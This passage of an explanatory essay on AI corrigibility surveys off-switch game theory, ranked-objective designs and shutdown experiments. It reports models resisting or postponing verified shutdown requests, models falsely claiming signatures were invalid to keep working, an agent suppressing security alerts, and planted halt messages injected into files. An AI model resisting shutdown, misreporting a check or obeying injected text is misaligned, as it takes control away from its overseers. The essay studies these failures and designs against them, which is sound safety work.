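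The argument is strongest when the fault lies in the standards the model uses for checking. The agent's misreading of the delivery date was a different kind of error, because checking the order record could reveal it whatever the agent valued. A model can also reject a good correction without having bad values, for example by mistaking a genuine amendment to a law for tampering.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even good values may not be enough to make an agent accept correction. If an agent treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect oversight to correct any of its mistakes, the chance that people will override it can only lower its expected success. An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to harm people, but it may still have a reason to prevent them from ever using their veto. Clark acknowledges that it is disputed how many systems hold their goals this way.

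The opposite argument is that a model that accepts correction from anyone is controlled by whoever reaches it, much as Ash was after adopting a stranger's editable constitution. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) reports a similar problem in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a draft. Reopening the model's earlier work to revision can let either correct evidence or an untrusted corruption determine the result. The paper concludes that any such system needs a separate policy on which evidence to trust.

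The argument that vigilance conflicts with accepting correction is about judging what a correction says, and the opposing argument is about failing to judge who sent it, so both can be right.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent that wants to serve a person would let that person switch it off. The agent has a plan whose value to the person it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides. Its incentive to wait is

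Δ = expected value of waiting − the higher of (expected value of acting at once, 0)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person blocks the plan when it is bad. So Δ is 7 − 4 = 3, and the agent should wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative with a person who always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

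People make mistakes, though, and a confident agent has less to learn from them:

| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

In this example, the agent gains by waiting only if the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. Sometimes this gives the right result. In one scenario from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the same calculation lets a badly trained agent that is 95% sure of itself bypass a competent adult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, describes the danger as a robot that is too certain of what the human wants and knows the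 human to be irrational.

An agent also has less incentive to wait if it doubts who holds the switch. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the "person" is an impostor who always makes the wrong choice. The overall error rate rises from 20% to 36%, and the value of waiting falls from 5 to 3.4 for the agent with 70% confidence, so it does better to act at once. If the agent can authenticate the person, waiting is worth 5 again. Checking the source can therefore make an agent more willing to accept correction.

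The game also assumes that the agent is already trying to do what is good for the person. An agent with a different goal gains nothing from learning what the person wants, so the result doesn't answer the argument about wrong values.

### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with robots that estimate a person's preferences from the orders and then decide whether to obey. People sometimes order things that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot with a perfect model of those preferences can always do better than a blindly obedient one.

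Real models of a person's preferences are imperfect, and the type of error affects how much a robot obeys. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. If the model includes irrelevant considerations, the robot obeys more, and still achieves more than it would by obeying blindly. If the shop's agent knew that the developer cared about speed and cost but had no concept of fraud, it would take an order to hold refunds as the developer's mistake, when the gap was in its own model.

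The paper suggests a way to notice such gaps. If the robot adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders so far, it should nearly always obey the first order, because one order is easy to explain. A robot that would disobey the first order is therefore probably missing something, and should become more obedient. A shop could run the same test on a new agent. If the agent objects to the developer's first amendment, the mistake is more likely to be in its model of the business than in the amendment.

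### Putting deference first

Another approach is to prevent the agent from weighing deference against its other aims at all. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority:

| Rank | Objective | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deference | Waiting for the human's decision |
| 2 | Access to the switch | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before |
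| 3 | Truthfulness | Saying only things that are true |
| 4 | Caution | Avoiding actions that remove future options |
| 5 | Task | Ordinary usefulness |

Each objective has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't compensate for a failure of deference. For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with deference first and the task last. Waiting scores 1 on deference and acting without permission scores −1, so acting loses 20 points. If the task score ranges from −1 to 1, acting can gain at most 2 points on the task. Nayebi proves that, in a version of the off-switch game, an agent that maximises the weighted sum of its scores waits, preserves the switch and tells the truth. If the agent has learned the objectives only approximately, the probability of a violation still stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

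The agent waits no matter how confident it is, so this answers the argument for conflict, which the original game doesn't. But the proof covers only agents that actually have these objectives, and ordinary training merges all of a model's norms into a single learned score.

Waiting for a human also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, since a corrigible agent can do harm with permission and an incorrigible one can happen to do good. Guaranteeing a benefit requires that the human switch the agent off whenever its plan is expected to do worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself do no harm on average. Carey and Everitt call the first condition "vigilance", and it leaves the human to do the checking that the agent has given up.

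Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines a goal as corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels, so the definition includes a check on the source. Hudson's method lets the agent refuse changes without penalty, predicts how well each action would turn out if the agent refused, and rewards the action by that prediction whether or not the agent refuses. Accepting changes earns a small bonus.

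Suppose an agent originally scores 10 for going straight to its target and refusing to shut down, 9 for taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal, and 6 for going straight and accepting shutdown. Under the new reward, with a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting shutdown scores 10.1, and the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent no longer has a reason to refuse shutdown or disable the signal. Hudson reports that this worked in simple grid worlds. When applied to language models through their prompts alone, it drastically reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down.

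### Shutdown relative to circumstances

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with the circumstances. Thorstad's version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request in circumstances C, doesn't try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, C covers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments don't show that such an agent would be hard to build.

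A request to stop changes the situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people would take that evidence seriously.

But the agent may have to judge whether it is in C, where the duty to stop applies. An agent with wrong values that is about to cause a catastrophe will probably think its plan is fine and conclude that it doesn't have to stop. Thorstad's definition still works for designers, who can use it to evaluate an agent without telling the agent to apply it. But if the agent used the definition as a rule, its bad judgement could again prevent its correction. Treating the request as evidence helps only if the agent gives it enough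 weight, which Clark's agent with a settled goal would not do.

Thorstad also warns that solutions can reduce an agent's performance too much. One training method makes agents indifferent to how long they run, so they have no reason to avoid shutdown. In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained this way chooses a two-step run about half the time and a five-step run the other half, even though the longer run would earn it more coins. The loss can grow without limit as the longer run offers more coins. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and argues that whether it is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

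### What shutdown experiments have found

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) still managed to answer further problems 88–95% of the time. A prompt that told them to comply with shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

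In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. They concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the prompt included instructions for allowing the shutdown, or a statement that a more capable system would replace them.

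These replies make a drive for self-preservation a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, since a clear instruction might override a model's weak tendency to keep itself running. The experiment also used a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. The practical lesson for builders is to state in a shutdown request that it takes priority over the current task, so that the agent doesn't have to work this out during an emergency.

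In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed another ambiguity by letting agents check who was asking them to stop. They inserted stop requests into recorded programming sessions and tested seven models, each of which could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask software to verify the request's signature. In about 63,000 tests, models postponed, refused or kept working in 0.8–3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7%, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

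Some models refused requests even after verification showed them to be genuine. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the failures to comply came after the software had verified the signature. Most of these models chose to postpone. In one programming benchmark, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Other failures are less worrying because the model may just have chosen the wrong command. In 18.5% of the classified failures from the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay but selected "postpone" anyway.

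Every signature in these tests was genuine, so an agent that obeyed any stop request without checking the signature would have got a perfect score. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 99.7% of the time but had verified the signature in only 6.9% of tests. The software also blocked all task commands and recorded only the immediate response. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore can't show whether an agent would have tried to prevent the request.

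### Vigilance and corrigibility in the same model

A smaller set of runs, without signatures, comes closest to measuring both abilities in the same models. In 50 Terminal-Bench 2 tests per model, Biyani and colleagues sent a message saying that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. In 32 others, they planted the same message in a file or query result that the agent read while working, and they counted stopping as an error. The last two columns use the measures from the earlier tests of correction and manipulation, with the usual adjustment for rates of 0% and 100%.

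| Model | Stopped for the overseer's message | Stopped for the planted message | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% | 2.4 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% | 1.5 | −1.6 |

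Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check where a request came from trade one failure for the other, either obeying planted requests or resisting genuine ones. They compare the planted message with an average over six kinds of genuine request, and models resisted some kinds much more than others. The tradeoff looks milder when the planted and genuine requests have the same wording. Six of the seven models stopped for the overseer at least 96% of the time, but how often they stopped for the planted message ranged from 3% to 81%. So a model can reliably stop for its overseer without stopping for everyone else.

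Each model saw only 32 planted messages, 20 of them in code files, so small differences between models are weak evidence. The overseer's message was also unsigned and arrived at the end of terminal output, so Qwen may have ignored it out of reasonable suspicion. The results also come from a single wording.

Adding the signature check seems to have made most models stop more often. On Terminal-Bench 2, across all six kinds of request, the stop rate rose from 53% to 74% for Qwen, from 71% to 94% for Kimi and from 77% to 94% for Fable 5, but fell from 93% to 72% for DeepSeek. The prompt in the runs with the check also identified a trusted operator and described each request as signed, so clearer instructions may explain part of the rise.

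None of these experiments gives the same model both valid and forged signatures, or tests whether a model with a known fault in its values accepts correction of it. *TRACER* (2026) trains models to keep a right answer against invalid evidence and to revise a wrong one when the evidence is valid, and treats these as separate behaviours. It calls this reward corrigibility, but it concerns answers to questions, and a model that revises its answers perfectly could still refuse to shut down.

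### Strict about the sender, lenient about stopping

The most promising way to reconcile vigilance with accepting correction is for the model to be strict about verifying who is speaking, but lenient about the content of an authenticated principal's requests to stop or restrict it. The model may object to such a request, but its compliance doesn't depend on whether it agrees. It still checks the content of requests that would give it new powers or have it do something new.

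This defeats the first step of the argument for conflict, at least for stops and restrictions. If the shop's agent cares too much about fast refunds, it can say that a one-day hold will annoy customers, but it must apply the hold, so its wrong values no longer affect the outcome.

They could still affect the check on the sender, because an agent that wants to continue has a reason to find the sender suspicious. In about 13 of nearly 21,000 responses in the developer sessions of Biyani and colleagues, the model justified not stopping by claiming that the signature was invalid, although the records show either a successful check or no check. That is very rare, but it is a good reason to have software outside the model verify signatures and, where possible, end the process itself. The model's corrigibility still matters, because an agent could start a sub-agent that the software can't stop or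 persuade its operators not to shut it down.

Unauthenticated requests are harder to handle. A builder can have the agent accept unverified requests to stop more readily than unverified permissions, because wrongly stopping usually does less harm than wrongly proceeding. If the agent pauses a refund by mistake, it can resume it an hour later, but if it pays out 240 pounds by mistake, the money may be gone. The threshold calculation for corrections applies here too, so the less harm a mistaken stop would do, the less evidence the agent should need before stopping.

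| Request to the support agent | From the authenticated developer | From unverified text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop work | Stop, and object if necessary | Pause the case concerned and ask the developer |
| Lower the refund limit to 100 pounds | Apply it | Refer larger refunds in this case until the developer answers |
| Raise the refund limit to 500 pounds | Apply it, unless it looks like a mistake | Keep the old limit |
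| Stop sending alerts to the security team | Get a second person's approval first | Keep sending them and report the request |

A request to suppress alerts looks like a restriction on the agent, but it reduces people's ability to oversee the agent. One of OpenAI's agents missed this difference when it took an instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress security alerts. An agent should therefore classify a request by its effect, and treat a restriction leniently only if people can still see what the agent is doing and stop it.

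Stopping can also be unsafe. An agent that stops after cancelling an order but before paying the refund leaves the customer without the machine or the money. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem. For the shop, the developer could specify a few points where the agent may stop, and have it finish or reverse the current payment before stopping.

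This leniency lets outsiders halt work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted messages, so anyone who could put a sentence into its files could have interrupted most of its tasks. At five minutes each, 100 false requests a day would take up more than eight hours of working time. The shop can limit the damage by letting unverified text pause only the sender's own case. A customer can already withdraw a refund request, so this gives an attacker almost no new power. Stopping the whole system should require authentication, and the developer's channel has to be quick enough to use in an emergency.

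### When the principal is the problem

Authentication shows that a request came through the developer's channel, but a thief may have stolen the key, or the developer may be dishonest. Under the strict-and-lenient rule, the thief can stop the agent or reduce its powers, which could be expensive but is usually reversible. A thief who wants the agent to do something new still has to get past its remaining checks, such as the higher-ranked rules that no developer can change. Those checks may not stop a thief from raising the refund limit, because a developer has the authority to raise it. The shop could require a second person's approval and a delay before any large increase takes effect.

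Restrictions can also be abusive. A dishonest shop might forbid the agent to mention refunds that customers are legally owed. Even if the agent is lenient about restrictions, it shouldn't have to help deceive customers, so it could decline to handle those conversations and say that it can't help. This refusal is compatible with the four conditions of Soares and colleagues as long as the agent doesn't resist being shut down or altered for refusing. The shop can then replace the agent with a more obliging one, and regulators and courts are responsible for preventing that.

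The rule works least well for retraining, which Soares and colleagues include in their first condition, because changing a model's values is not clearly a restriction or a permission. An agent that resisted retraining by a thief would be protecting good values, but an agent with bad values would resist its legitimate developer in the same way and might feel equally justified. Letting the agent decide therefore brings back the conflict between vigilance and accepting correction. It is safer for several people to share control over who may retrain the agent, so that a thief can't do it with one stolen key.

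Those controls have to prevent bad changes, because detecting one afterwards may be impossible in general. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible, but a shop that suspects tampering would do better to restore a version of the agent from before the theft.
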